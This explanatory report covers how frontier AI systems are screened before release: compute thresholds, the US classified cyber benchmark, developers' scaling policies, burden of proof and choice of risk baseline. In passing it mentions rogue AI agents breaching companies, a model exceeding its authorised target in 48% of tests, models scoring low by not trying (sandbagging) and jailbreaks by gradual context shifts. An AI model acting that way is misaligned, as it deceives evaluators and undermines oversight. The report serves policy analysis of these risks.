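# Screening frontier AI systems before release, and when uncertainty justifies withholding approval

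## What it means to screen an AI system before release

Screening an AI system before release means making a quick first decision on whether it needs fuller assessment before the public gets it. This report covers frontier AI systems, which are general-purpose systems at or near the highest level of capability at the time, such as the newest models behind commercial chatbots and coding agents. Such a system could help someone build a weapon or break into a power company's network, or could act in damaging ways that its developer never intended. Withdrawing a system after release does not undo the harm it has already caused, and a developer that has published the model's weights (the file of numbers that determines how the model behaves) cannot withdraw it at all.

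Regulators have screened drugs, aircraft and building projects for decades, and much of the vocabulary people now apply to AI comes from those fields.

### The sequence of steps

"Screening" has a settled legal meaning in environmental impact assessment. The European Union's *Directive 2011/92/EU* (2011) requires this assessment before authorities approve projects likely to have significant effects on the environment, such as motorways or large quarries. The law presumes that projects listed in Annex I have significant effects, so they go straight to assessment. For projects listed in Annex II, the authority must first decide whether an assessment is needed, and this decision is called screening. The authority can examine each project individually, apply thresholds fixed in advance, or do both.

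*Environmental Impact Assessment of Projects* (Fisker, Kjellerup and colleagues, 2017), guidance written for the European Commission, describes two competing aims. Screening should catch every project likely to do significant damage, but it should also exempt the rest from assessment, which costs public and private money. Screening decides only whether a project needs a full assessment, and that assessment may find the project harmless. Since a 2014 amendment, the authority has had 90 days to decide from the day the developer submits all the required information, with extensions in exceptional cases. It must also publish its main reasons, including when it decides that no assessment is necessary. The EU's Court of Justice has held that those reasons must be good enough for an interested party to judge whether to appeal.

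Carried over to AI, the sequence runs like this:

1. A trigger sends the system to the reviewers. This is some measured fact, such as the amount of computing power that went into training or a score on a test of dangerous ability.
2. The reviewers screen the system, which means deciding quickly whether it could be dangerous enough to justify detailed work.
3. If so, fuller assessment follows. Testers probe the system at length and the developer submits its own evidence.
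4. Whoever has the authority then clears the system, clears it with conditions (access for a small vetted group, say), or refuses.

*Certified Safe* (2024) describes these steps in some detail, proposing to regulate frontier AI the way the United States certifies aircraft. A company would need authorisation before training any model with more than some large amount of computation. During training, the regulator would list the requirements for legal release, and the company would plan experiments to show that the model met each one. After training, the company would run the experiments and the regulator would check them. A model that passed would get a deployment card stating the conditions of its release, so nearly every clearance would be conditional. *Certified Safe* acknowledges that nobody yet has a complete list of requirements that would guarantee a model's readiness, or reliable experiments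 to show that a model meets each one.

Uncertainty is easy to handle at the screening stage because the project can be sent for a fuller assessment. For Europe's protected habitats, according to *General approach and principles during screening and appropriate assessment*, an authority that cannot exclude significant effects with certainty must order that assessment. This rule is strict, but it only adds time and expense. If the fuller assessment also ends in doubt, there may be no further stage to send the project to. The environmental directive gives little guidance in that case. It requires authorities to consider the findings when they decide on consent, but does not tell them to refuse.

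### Who can act, and with what force

The developer can take part in every step of screening, and for frontier AI it does most of the screening itself. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* reported that much of the testing in November 2026 still took place inside the companies that build the models. Outside evaluators can repeat the developer's tests or design their own, but only with the access the developer gives them. This is why Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, included evaluators with "employee-like access" in an outline for legislation he published on 30 November 2026, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026).

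Governments have mostly relied on voluntary agreements with developers. In May 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US Commerce Department testing body, signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that allow it to evaluate their models before public release. Similar agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI date from 2024, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. In August the White House completed a framework for testing the hacking abilities of advanced models, weeks after rogue AI agents breached companies. That framework is also voluntary (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*).

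By November the testing body had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The Associated Press, in *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), put its allocation at $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets. The centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials said the White House had recently asked it to report to the White House informally, which worries critics who want technical findings kept separate from politics.

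In a voluntary review, the developer decides whether to submit the model and what to do if the evaluators find something alarming. It may well act responsibly, since it could otherwise damage its reputation or face legal action, but the evaluators cannot force it to. A legal power to refuse approval takes the second decision away from the developer, and there is more than one form of this power.

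The strongest form of screening is what *Certified Safe* calls approval regulation. A firm may not sell a product, or in some cases even develop it, until a regulator has explicitly approved it based on experiments that demonstrate its safety. Some laws bind the regulator as well. The Office for Environmental Protection, an environmental watchdog, notes that the law in Northern Ireland prohibits planning authorities from granting permission for a development that needs an environmental assessment until someone has carried one out.

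A power to block is weaker, because the release goes ahead unless officials step in. Several American proposals of late 2026 take this approach. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that Senate negotiators wanted a duty of care for AI companies and a federal power to stop unsafe models. Amodei's November outline would let the government halt the development of a model that had become too powerful to contain easily, according to The Business Times' *'Beyond our control'*.

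The choice between these forms matters most when the regulator is slow or short of staff. If the regulator doesn't act, the system can be released under a power to block but not under a requirement of approval. The American drug law of 1938 fell between the two. It required manufacturers to submit evidence of safety, but gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) only 60 days to reject a drug. Congress extended that to 180 days in 1962. An agency with $10 million a year and a handful of large models to review every few months would soon run into the same problem.

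### Two errors, and who loses when the evidence runs out

Reviewers can make the wrong decision by approving a system that proves dangerous or by refusing one that would have been acceptable.

The FDA gained its power over new drugs because a company wrongly approved its own product without any regulator's review. In 1937 the S. E. Massengill company created a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a drug for strep throat. Its control laboratory cleared the liquid after checking its flavour, appearance and fragrance, but nobody tested whether it was poisonous. It contained diethylene glycol, a deadly compound used as antifreeze, and more than 100 people had died by the time inspectors recovered the remaining stock. *Certified Safe* uses this case to argue that AI is now in roughly the position drugs were in then, with safety testing left to the makers.

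Wrong refusals are harder to detect than wrong approvals. If a regulator holds back a model that would have helped doctors diagnose a disease earlier, the patients who suffer as a result will probably never know, and no one sees how the model would have behaved in use. The regulator may learn of its mistake only if another country releases something similar and nothing bad happens. Public anger therefore falls mostly on wrong approvals because they are more visible, and this is not evidence that wrong refusals do less harm.

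When the evidence is poor, the rules of proof largely determine which error a regulator will tend to make. ICLR's *Burden and standard of proof*, a glossary entry from a British publisher of law reports, defines the standard of proof as the degree to which a party must prove its case, and the burden of proof as the requirement to meet that standard. The party with the burden therefore loses if the evidence falls short of the standard. In England, a criminal prosecutor carries the burden and must make the jury sure of guilt, which lawyers unofficially call the 99% test. A civil claimant also carries the burden but has to show only that the claim is more likely true than not.

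Two American proposals from 2026 place the burden of proof on different parties. In a June essay welcoming a Trump administration executive order, Amodei wrote that frontier models should be tested and audited as aircraft are, and that release "should be blocked or reversed" if they fall short of high safety standards. Read literally, this requires the developer to show that its model is safe enough. A draft bill that Anthropic took to lawmakers in October would instead require the government to show that a model is dangerous. The government could block a model if it determined that the model imminently risked killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage (Bloomberg, *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers*, 2026).

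The June rule and the October draft can lead to opposite decisions even when everyone agrees on the facts about a model. Suppose that evaluators spend six weeks on a new model and fail to get a workable plan for a mass-casualty attack out of it, but their best team is still making progress when time runs out. Under the June rule, the model stays in the laboratory because the developer has not shown that it meets a high standard. Under the October draft, it goes on sale, since officials cannot determine that it poses an imminent risk of the stated size.

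The June and October texts also differ in their standards, because "imminently" is a demanding word. Lawmakers can set the burden of proof and the standard separately. They could leave the burden with the government but let it act on reasonable suspicion, or put the burden on the developer but require little proof. Standards borrowed from the courts fit this subject badly. A developer who had to show only that its model was more likely safe than not could release one with a 49% chance of causing a catastrophe. Even the 99% test would allow a 1% chance, which no one would accept for a passenger aircraft.

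Procedure can determine who bears the burden of proof, even if no one has argued about who should. The Open University's *Different levels of proof* explains that whoever starts a case generally has to prove it. A company starts the case if it must apply for approval, whereas a regulator starts it if it must issue an order to stop a release. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton has called for requiring companies to apply for approval internationally. Libnanews' *AI* reported that he proposed an authority inspired by drug control, to which companies would submit evidence comparing a model's expected benefits with its possible damage before putting it on the market.

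### Three states of knowledge

How often the burden of proof decides the outcome depends on what assessors can find out. Sometimes they know the probability of a harm. US airlines make more than ten million flights a year, and an actuary can calculate an accident rate from a record that large. People may still disagree about whether that known rate is acceptable.

More often assessors can only put limits on the probability. Suppose that testers send a model 3,000 harmful requests and it refuses all of them. If each request has the same independent chance *p* of succeeding, the chance that all *n* fail is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting that equal to 0.05 and solving gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, so the testers can say with 95% confidence that the chance of success is below about one in a thousand. But a model that received a million such requests a day could answer a thousand of them and still be within that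 limit. The calculation also holds only if the test requests resemble those that people make later, and they may not, because attackers choose the requests that work.

In the remaining state, nobody has thought of the harm, so no one has designed a test for it or can put even a rough limit on it. Thalidomide came close to this. Frances Kelsey, a medical officer at the FDA, rejected the application to sell the drug in the United States before doctors established that it causes birth defects. She could refuse without knowing about that harm because the manufacturer had to prove the drug safe. The same power would have let her reject a harmless drug with equally little evidence of safety.

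Frontier AI tends to fall into these last two states, partly because a new model has no record of use, and by the time it has one, its developer has usually moved on to a successor. A general-purpose model also has no fixed list of uses from which to draw up a list of harms. Newer models also carry out long tasks with outside tools and remember earlier parts of a conversation. According to Business Standard, Anthropic itself argued in a November 2026 paper that tests based on single prompts and refusal rates may miss how a model behaves in real use. A user can gradually change the context until the model gives an answer it would have refused at the start.

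Abilities may also arrive without warning. *Certified Safe* describes unpredictable jumps, in which a model can suddenly solve a kind of problem that its predecessors could not solve at all. Some researchers dispute this and suspect that the jumps come from how people score the tests. *Certified Safe* responds that testing is infrequent and imperfect enough for the jumps to be surprising in practice, whether or not the underlying ability improves smoothly. This seems right as a practical point, since a regulator who learns of an ability only after release is not helped by knowing that finer measurement would have predicted it.

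So a fuller assessment of a frontier system can easily end with the testers unable to show that it is dangerous and the developer unable to show that it is safe. More testing may reduce the uncertainty, but at some point somebody has to decide whether to approve the release, even if neither has been shown.

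## How a system is selected for fuller assessment

A trigger has to work before anyone has studied the system closely, so it must rest on something quick to measure. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) recommends using the computation spent on training as a first filter, because developers know it early, and using the model's measured capabilities to decide whether it needs more safeguards. Measuring the risk itself would be ideal, but nobody can estimate it for an AI model with anything like the precision used in aviation. The paper cites the American rule that failures preventing continued safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. For AI, it recommends using risk estimates to help set the capability thresholds.

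The EU and some American states use training compute to select systems for fuller assessment, while the US government uses a test of hacking ability. Developers have their own rules about when a new model needs a full round of tests.

### Training compute

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. For most language models it is roughly 6 × *N* × *D*, where *N* is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and *D* is the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. Each parameter takes part in about two operations per token when the model makes a prediction, and about four more when the training software calculates how to adjust the parameter. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of data needs about 9 × 10^24 operations. With 120 billion parameters and the same data, it needs about 1.1 × 10^25.

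The EU's AI Act classifies these two models differently. It puts its heaviest duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a class that includes any model with "high-impact capabilities". According to the European Commission's *Article 51*, the law presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Ten thousand chips, each doing 400 trillion useful operations a second, would reach that total in 29 days.

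The developer measures its own compute. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*, it must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the compute threshold or learning that it will, and the notice must include the estimate and the method behind it. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's summary of the Commission's guidelines, adds that this duty may arise before training is complete. That is reasonable, because a company has to reserve chips long before it uses them. Compute is attractive as a trigger mainly because few other facts about a model are available so early.

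A developer can still release a model that crosses the compute threshold, but it must evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks throughout its life, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. The developer can also argue for an exception by demonstrating from the model's capabilities that it does not present a systemic risk despite the compute used to train it, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025). Orrick notes that the developer bears the burden of rebutting the presumption of systemic risk, so a model whose capabilities remain unclear stays in the stricter class.

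The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the threshold, either on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of scientists. Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* lists factors the Commission must consider, including the number of parameters and the quality or size of the training data. The Commission has to act first here, so it needs to know enough about the model to suspect a risk. It may not notice a small developer's unexpectedly dangerous model until the model is on sale.

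California and New York set the threshold at 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's. They took this figure from President Biden's 2023 executive order, since revoked, which required developers to report large training runs. California's 2025 law, SB 53, counts operations used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) as well as the original run. Large developers of models above the threshold must publish a safety framework and, when they release a new model, a summary of their assessment of catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, takes much the same approach. A model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations would therefore come under the EU's stricter duties but would not count as a frontier model in California.

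Any fixed compute threshold becomes a worse guide to danger as methods improve. Suppose that better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given level of ability every year. An ability that takes 8 × 10^25 operations today would take 10^25 in three years, and after that a developer could build it without exceeding the European threshold. The largest companies would still exceed it because they keep spending more, but followers could stay below it and reach the same dangerous ability later, more cheaply and perhaps with weaker safeguards. Falling hardware prices cause the opposite error, since more and more unremarkable models exceed 10^25 operations and need attention. *Recital 111* of the Act calls for adjusting the threshold as algorithms and hardware improve, and for supplementing it with benchmarks of capability.

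Distillation creates a different gap, because a developer can train a small model on the answers of a large one and give it much of the large one's ability with a fraction of the compute. LexisNexis' *EU AI Act systemic-risk designations* (2025) named distillation, along with efficiency gains and reinforcement learning, as a reason the European threshold was already weakening in February 2025. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 close part of the gap. Under these guidelines, Technology's Legal Edge reports, a smaller variant still counts as a general-purpose model if the larger model it came from did. But a company can also distil a competitor's model by sending it millions of questions over the internet, and may not know how much compute went into the original.

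Training compute does not include the computation used when a model runs. A developer can let a finished model reason for longer before it answers, or let it attempt a task many times and keep the best result. If a model breaks into a certain kind of server on 5% of its attempts, 50 independent attempts give it a 92% chance (1 − 0.95^50) of succeeding at least once. Repeated attempts work particularly well for hacking because the attacker can tell immediately whether an attempt worked.

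The compute trigger still has some use because a developer would struggle to hide a training run that occupies ten thousand chips for a month, but could quite easily get a low score on a test by not trying very hard. Koessler and colleagues call training compute "a very imperfect proxy for risk" but still want to keep it as a filter. It works badly when the law treats models below the threshold as safe, but better when other triggers can catch what it misses.

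### The American test of hacking ability

The US government chose to measure a dangerous ability directly. In April 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws unknown to the software's makers) in major operating systems and web browsers. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. According to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*, he had abandoned an earlier draft that would have given the government 90 days of access to each model.

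The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave officials 60 days to build the system. Section 3(a) directs them to develop a classified benchmarking process for "advanced cyber capabilities" and to determine the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects sensitive government networks, makes that determination after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and others.

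Under the voluntary framework described in Section 3(b), a developer can ask the government whether a model still in development qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before the planned release to "other trusted partners", and can work with the government to choose those partners. The access period comes before this limited release, although news reports often describe it as 30 days before public release. Thirty days is a maximum, so a developer could offer a week and still be within the order's terms.

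Section 3(b) does not oblige a developer to ask. Section 3(c) adds that nothing in the section "shall be construed to authorize" mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting for new AI models. This limits how officials may read section 3, but does not remove their powers under other laws. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which removed them from public access. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that this turned the framework into de facto licensing because other developers had now seen what might happen to them. It cites OpenAI's agreement two weeks later to limit the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The inference is plausible, though a developer might also agree because it shares the government's worry. Lawyers at Ropes & Gray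 make a milder prediction that does not depend on threats. They say a voluntary scheme tends to become the standard by which people judge other companies if most large ones take part.

The benchmark has a narrower reach than a compute threshold because it measures only cyber abilities. A model that could coach a beginner through making a pathogen would not trigger it unless the model was also good at hacking. Within cybersecurity, though, the benchmark can catch models that a compute threshold misses. A small distilled model that finds vulnerabilities as well as Mythos does would score highly even if its training used little compute, provided its developer submitted it.

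Officials finished the framework on time, at the start of August, but declined to publish it. Under the order, the benchmark and the threshold are classified, but the framework itself is not. A White House official told reporters that the framework being unclassified did not mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone" (Axios, *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft, according to The Next Web. The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) listed which models the framework covers among the things the public did not know.

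Some of the framework's contents leaked. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) cites people briefed at the White House as saying that the framework defines a covered model as a closed-source one with "state-of-the-art" capabilities and "national security risks", but does not clearly define either term. Officials encouraged companies to submit versions as close as possible to the ones they planned to release. During the review, the developer would have to restrict its employees' access to the model and log who used it.

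If these reports are right, the framework leaves out open models, whose weights anyone can download. This is odd for a screening system, since nobody can withdraw these models once they are released. The omission makes some sense if open models remain well behind the best closed ones, because the government would already have seen their abilities in a closed model. It makes less sense if the gap closes, or if an open model is better at hacking in particular.

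### Should the trigger be secret?

Some secrecy is easy to defend. If the government published its test problems, developers could train on them, even by accident, and high scores would then be weak evidence of what a model could do against a real network. A detailed list of the skills that worry the NSA would also interest foreign hackers. A column in Semafor argues that the framework's real use is to give the government a head start on new offensive and defensive cyber abilities, which any government would want to keep private. The column also suggests that critics overestimate what officials are hiding, because the science of certifying a model as safe doesn't exist yet.

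Most of the objections concern the rules around the test. Ropes & Gray point out that developers may not know in advance whether their model meets the threshold, and that the public cannot comment on the criteria, as it usually can when a federal agency sets a standard. Foreign developers also face the problem of handing an unreleased model to an American intelligence agency. Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* notes that the European criteria are public. European developers can also contest their classification. The American order expressly creates no right enforceable in court against the government.

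Secrecy also affects competition. Stan's *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (2026) reported that officials had previewed the framework to a selected group of companies and largely left out smaller and open-source developers. According to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026), those left out did not know which models count, where the thresholds lie or who the trusted partners are. Large developers already have security teams and contacts in government, and Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) warns that a smaller company may struggle to get through a classified evaluation. On 3 August, five Democratic senators asked for a public framework. In September, more than 25 organisations from the left and right did the same in Americans for Responsible Innovation's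 *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026).

A more technical objection is that nobody can catch the NSA's mistakes. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the order for letting the NSA director both set the standard and decide which models meet it. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, act as outside assessors, with federal agencies keeping the final decision. These centres already have secure facilities and cleared staff, and they take no money from the developers they would assess. However, they would be less independent of the government than of the companies. They depend on federal contracts, and the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, would choose them. They could find errors in the test but might be slow to complain about how officials used it.

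Deliberate abuse is also a danger. The Center for American Progress gives the example of an administration that, before an election, secretly names one party's national committee a trusted partner but not the other's. An administration could also hold back one company's model while letting a rival's through. There is no evidence that either has happened, but secret criteria would make it hard to find out.

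The two sides disagree less than they seem to, since the coalition's letter accepts that officials may have legitimate reasons to withhold portions of the framework. It asks for the framework's "standards, requirements, structure, and operational details". The government could publish the kinds of model the framework covers, the time limits, the officials responsible and the qualifications for a trusted partner without revealing any test problems. Whether to publish the threshold score is harder to decide. A developer that knew the score could aim to land just below it. If it did so by making the model worse at hacking, the public would be better off. The problem arises only if the developer lowers the score without lowering the ability. Keeping the score secret gives some protection against that, but this is a much weaker reason for withholding the whole framework than for withholding the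 score.

### Developers' own rules

A developer knows about a new model months before any government does, so its own rules decide when most full assessments begin. Early versions of these rules set numerical thresholds for "effective compute", which is training compute adjusted for better methods. A model trained with twice the computation and an algorithm twice as efficient has four times the effective compute. The legal thresholds don't account for better methods, but the developer has to estimate the adjustment itself.

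Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, required testing at every fourfold increase in effective compute and every three months, to catch improvements from fine-tuning. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, used a twofold increase. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, aimed to test at every sixfold increase or every three months of fine-tuning progress. A 64-fold increase in effective compute would lead to six rounds of tests at twofold intervals, three at fourfold intervals and two at sixfold intervals.

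Anthropic revised its rule in October 2024 so that a quick preliminary check decided whether a model needed a comprehensive assessment. A model qualified if it was "notably more capable" than the last model to receive one, which meant a fourfold gain in effective compute on automated tests in risky fields. It also qualified if six months of fine-tuning and similar improvements had built up. If Anthropic had instead compared each model only with its immediate predecessor, three successive threefold improvements would have produced a 27-fold increase without a full assessment.

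Later versions rely more on judgement. OpenAI's framework of April 2025 applies to any new or updated deployment with a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold whose risks its existing safeguards do not cover. This can include a distilled model that turns out unexpectedly capable, an important agent that only OpenAI's own staff use, or an old model under new conditions, such as when OpenAI decides to release its weights or lets customers fine-tune it. A legal threshold based on training compute would not capture such changes in deployment. OpenAI runs automated tests first, and a high enough score leads to a "deep dive", in which experts examine the capability more closely.

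Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework calls for a risk assessment before the first external release of a new frontier model. Later versions of that model need another assessment only if they have meaningful new capabilities or perform materially better. Anthropic's rewrite, which took effect in February 2026, departs furthest from the old approach, partly replacing the fourfold rule with a regular schedule. Anthropic now publishes risk reports every three to six months that cover its models together. If it releases a significantly more capable model between reports, it must explain how that model changes the analysis.

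These changes help in one respect, because better tools or longer reasoning can make a model more dangerous without increasing its effective compute. They also make the rules harder to enforce. An outsider with access to the records could check whether compute had quadrupled, but the company decides whether an improvement is "material" or a chance "plausible". It makes that decision while rivals are preparing their own releases and a full assessment would take weeks. The company may also give a lighter review to a model it judges similar to one already found safe. A sensible compromise would keep a numerical threshold that always triggers an assessment, so that the company's judgement could bring an assessment forward but not postpone it indefinitely.

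### What happens when the trigger moves

Where the trigger is set affects how many systems reviewers must assess in full and how many dangerous ones skip that assessment. Suppose that developers produce 1,000 systems, of which 50 are dangerous. Screening flags 45 of the dangerous ones (90%) and wrongly flags 190 of the other 950 (20%), so reviewers must assess 235 systems in full. If they identify 80% of the dangerous systems among these, they catch 36. The other 14 dangerous systems get clearance, nine after a full assessment and five without one.

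If the first stage catches 90% of dangerous systems and the second catches 80% of those passed to it, together they catch only 0.9 × 0.8 = 72%. Of the 235 flagged systems, only 45 (19%) are dangerous, so a flag is a good reason to examine a system more closely, but not to refuse it.

Suppose 20% of the acceptable systems sent to fuller assessment are wrongly refused. That gives 38 wrong refusals, slightly more than the number of dangerous systems caught. The table compares this trigger with a looser one, which flags fewer systems, and a tighter one, which flags more. The last row shows the results with no trigger, when every system gets fuller assessment.

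| Trigger | Dangerous systems flagged | Acceptable systems flagged | Full assessments | Dangerous systems caught | Dangerous systems cleared | Acceptable systems refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looser | 35 (70%) | 95 (10%) | 130 | 28 | 22 | 19 |
| Original | 45 (90%) | 190 (20%) | 235 | 36 | 14 | 38 |
| Tighter | 50 (100%) | 475 (50%) | 525 | 40 | 10 | 95 |
| None | 50 (100%) | 950 (100%) | 1,000 | 40 | 10 | 190 |

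Moving from the looser trigger to the original one requires 105 more assessments and causes 19 more wrong refusals, but catches eight more dangerous systems. Tightening it again requires 290 more assessments and causes 57 more wrong refusals, but catches four more dangerous systems. Each extra catch takes about 13 assessments in the first case and more than 70 in the second. Whether catching the last four justifies the extra assessments and refusals depends on how much harm those systems would do. If each could kill thousands of people, 290 assessments would be a small burden by comparison.

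No trigger in the table catches more than 40 dangerous systems, because fuller assessment misses a fifth of those sent to it. Raising the assessment's catch rate from 80% to 90% under the original trigger would catch 40 or 41, about as many as the tightest trigger does, without any extra assessments. A regulator with money to spend might therefore do better to improve its tests than to send more systems to fuller assessment.

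The table also overstates the benefit of the tighter triggers, because it uses the same catch rate even when assessors have more than twice as many systems to examine. With the same staff, they would probably spend less time on each one. If their catch rate fell from 80% to 70%, they would catch 35 dangerous systems under the tighter trigger, one fewer than under the original. The table also applies the same catch rate to the five systems the original trigger misses, which may well be harder to catch than the other 45, since a dangerous ability that does not show up in a quick test may not show up in a longer one either.

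A regulator can also combine triggers. Suppose a compute threshold and a capability test each match the looser trigger in the table, flagging 70% of dangerous systems and 10% of acceptable ones, and their errors are independent. If meeting either one is enough for assessment, together they flag 1 − 0.3² = 91% of dangerous systems and 1 − 0.9² = 19% of acceptable ones, almost exactly the same rates as the original trigger. If a system must meet both, the figures fall to 49% and 1%. Real triggers overlap, because models trained with more compute also tend to score higher on tests, so the gain from combining them would be smaller. Even so, this is a good argument for using compute alongside a capability test, as the EU does in part by letting the Commission designate models below its compute threshold.

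In reality nobody knows the figure of 50, and the regulator sees only the dangerous systems that assessment catches. The regulator could check its trigger by fully assessing a random sample of the systems that were not flagged. The original trigger leaves 765 systems unflagged, including the five dangerous ones. A sample of 50 would include at least one of the five only about 29% of the time, and assessors might then fail to recognise it. Most such audits would find nothing, and the regulator would learn little about whether its trigger was missing five dangerous systems or none.

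## What a new system's capabilities are compared with

Once a trigger has flagged a system, reviewers have to decide how dangerous it is. They usually do this by comparing it with something else, called the baseline. They might say that the new model is a little more capable than the last one, or that it gives no more help than a search engine. Reviewers who agree on every measurement can still disagree about how dangerous a model is because they use different baselines.

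Suppose that 1,000 people each spend a month trying to break into hospital networks. Five of them would have succeeded with the tools of 2023, and six would succeed with today's search engines and hacking software but no AI model. The developer's previous model raises the number to 12, the best model anyone has released raises it to 19, and the new model raises it to 20.

| Baseline | Successes with the baseline | Successes with the new model | Increase |
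|---|---|---|---|
| Tools of 2023 | 5 | 20 | 300% |
| Ordinary tools today | 6 | 20 | 233% |
| Developer's previous model | 12 | 20 | 67% |
| Best released model | 19 | 20 | 5% |

A rule that rejects any model more than 10% above its baseline would approve this model if the baseline were the best released model, and reject it under any other baseline.

### Four possible baselines

One option is to compare a new system with the world as it was at a fixed date. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), a survey by an association of leading developers, Anthropic used 2023 as its baseline when it assessed a model's risks before adding safeguards. A model passes easily if the help it gives was already available then, as most textbook chemistry was. Fewer models pass as they improve, which is the purpose of fixing a date. But this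 comparison ignores later changes in the rest of the world. If hospitals have since repaired their networks, a model that would have been alarming in 2023 may do little damage now. The baseline also gets harder to reproduce, because researchers who run controlled trials of uplift would need a comparison group with the older tools, and many search engines now put AI-written answers above the links.

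Other developers compare a model with the best systems already available. Microsoft includes open-weight models in the comparison, and Meta asks whether a model enables outcomes that existing tools, including other frontier models, do not. This makes it easy to approve any model that is catching up with the leader, and it leaves out whether the leader should have been released. The comparison can also miss differences in safeguards. In the example, the best released model helps 19 people succeed. If its developer blocked most such requests, the number who succeed in practice might be closer to 12, and a new model without safeguards would then add eight successes instead of one.

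A developer's own previous model is the most convenient baseline because the developer has all the data. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, made this comparison for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model. METR had already found that small steps beyond GPT-5 were unlikely to pose certain risks, and it judged the new model to be such a step. Its best estimate was that the new model could succeed half the time on tasks that take a skilled person 2 hours 42 minutes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* puts GPT-5 at about 2 hours 17 minutes. But the range for the new model was 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes, so by this measure it could have been anywhere from about half to two and a half times as capable as GPT-5.

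Comparing a new model with its predecessor makes frequent small updates easy to approve, and it hides how much the models have changed since the last one that anyone examined thoroughly. It is also easy to improve on a predecessor that behaved badly. In announcing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, OpenAI reported that the model never went beyond its authorised target in a test where GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, did so 48% of the time. That result is useful to a customer choosing between the two, but a regulator would also want to know how many attempts the 0% is based on.

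Finally, reviewers can compare a new system with what a malicious user could do with ordinary tools. Under Amazon's framework, they look for "material" uplift beyond public research and existing tools. This makes it easy to approve a model that mostly repeats what is in a library. But the comparison can hide large differences between users, because a model that adds nothing for a trained chemist may help a beginner a great deal. "Existing tools" also come to include last year's AI models, so the baseline becomes the best released system without anyone deciding to change it.

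The baseline can even be a rate of progress. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that Anthropic plans to have stronger security and monitoring in place by the time its AI lets it make two years of progress in one. METR examined the company's data for 11 weeks and estimated that by October 2026 Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reported METR's caution that earlier progress may have been unusually slow. If normal progress were 30% faster than in the reference period, the estimate would fall to about 1.5 times, and Anthropic would seem further from its threshold even though its current work had not changed.

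### Fixed standards and marginal risk

The Frontier Model Forum describes a choice between two approaches. A fixed historical standard sets the acceptable level of risk at one date and never adjusts it. A marginal assessment counts only the risk that a new model adds to what is already possible.

The argument for marginal assessment is that refusing approval should prevent some harm. If nine other models already give an attacker the same help, withholding the tenth protects nobody. Its users lose the benefits, and its developer loses business to rivals who may be less careful. The Forum also notes that threats change for reasons unrelated to AI, and that a developer may be unable to maintain a strict standard while others ignore it.

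The case for a fixed standard is that people have to live with the total risk. A hospital faces every attacker and every model those attackers can get, and a series of marginal assessments doesn't measure that combined threat. The Forum uses the term "risk creep" for what happens when many models each add too little risk to cross a threshold but together add a lot. One irresponsible developer can also shift the baseline for everybody by releasing a dangerous model. Under a fixed standard, developers can't gain permission by waiting for someone else to release a similar model first, and outsiders can compare this year's decisions with last year's.

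Marginal assessments also depend on the order in which developers release models. Suppose that three developers ask a regulator to clear equally dangerous models. If the regulator refuses the first, it has the same reason to refuse the other two, and all three stay off the market. If a foreign developer then releases a similar model, the regulator has to clear all three, although they are just as dangerous as before. Several developers' own frameworks similarly allow weaker safeguards after a rival releases a model.

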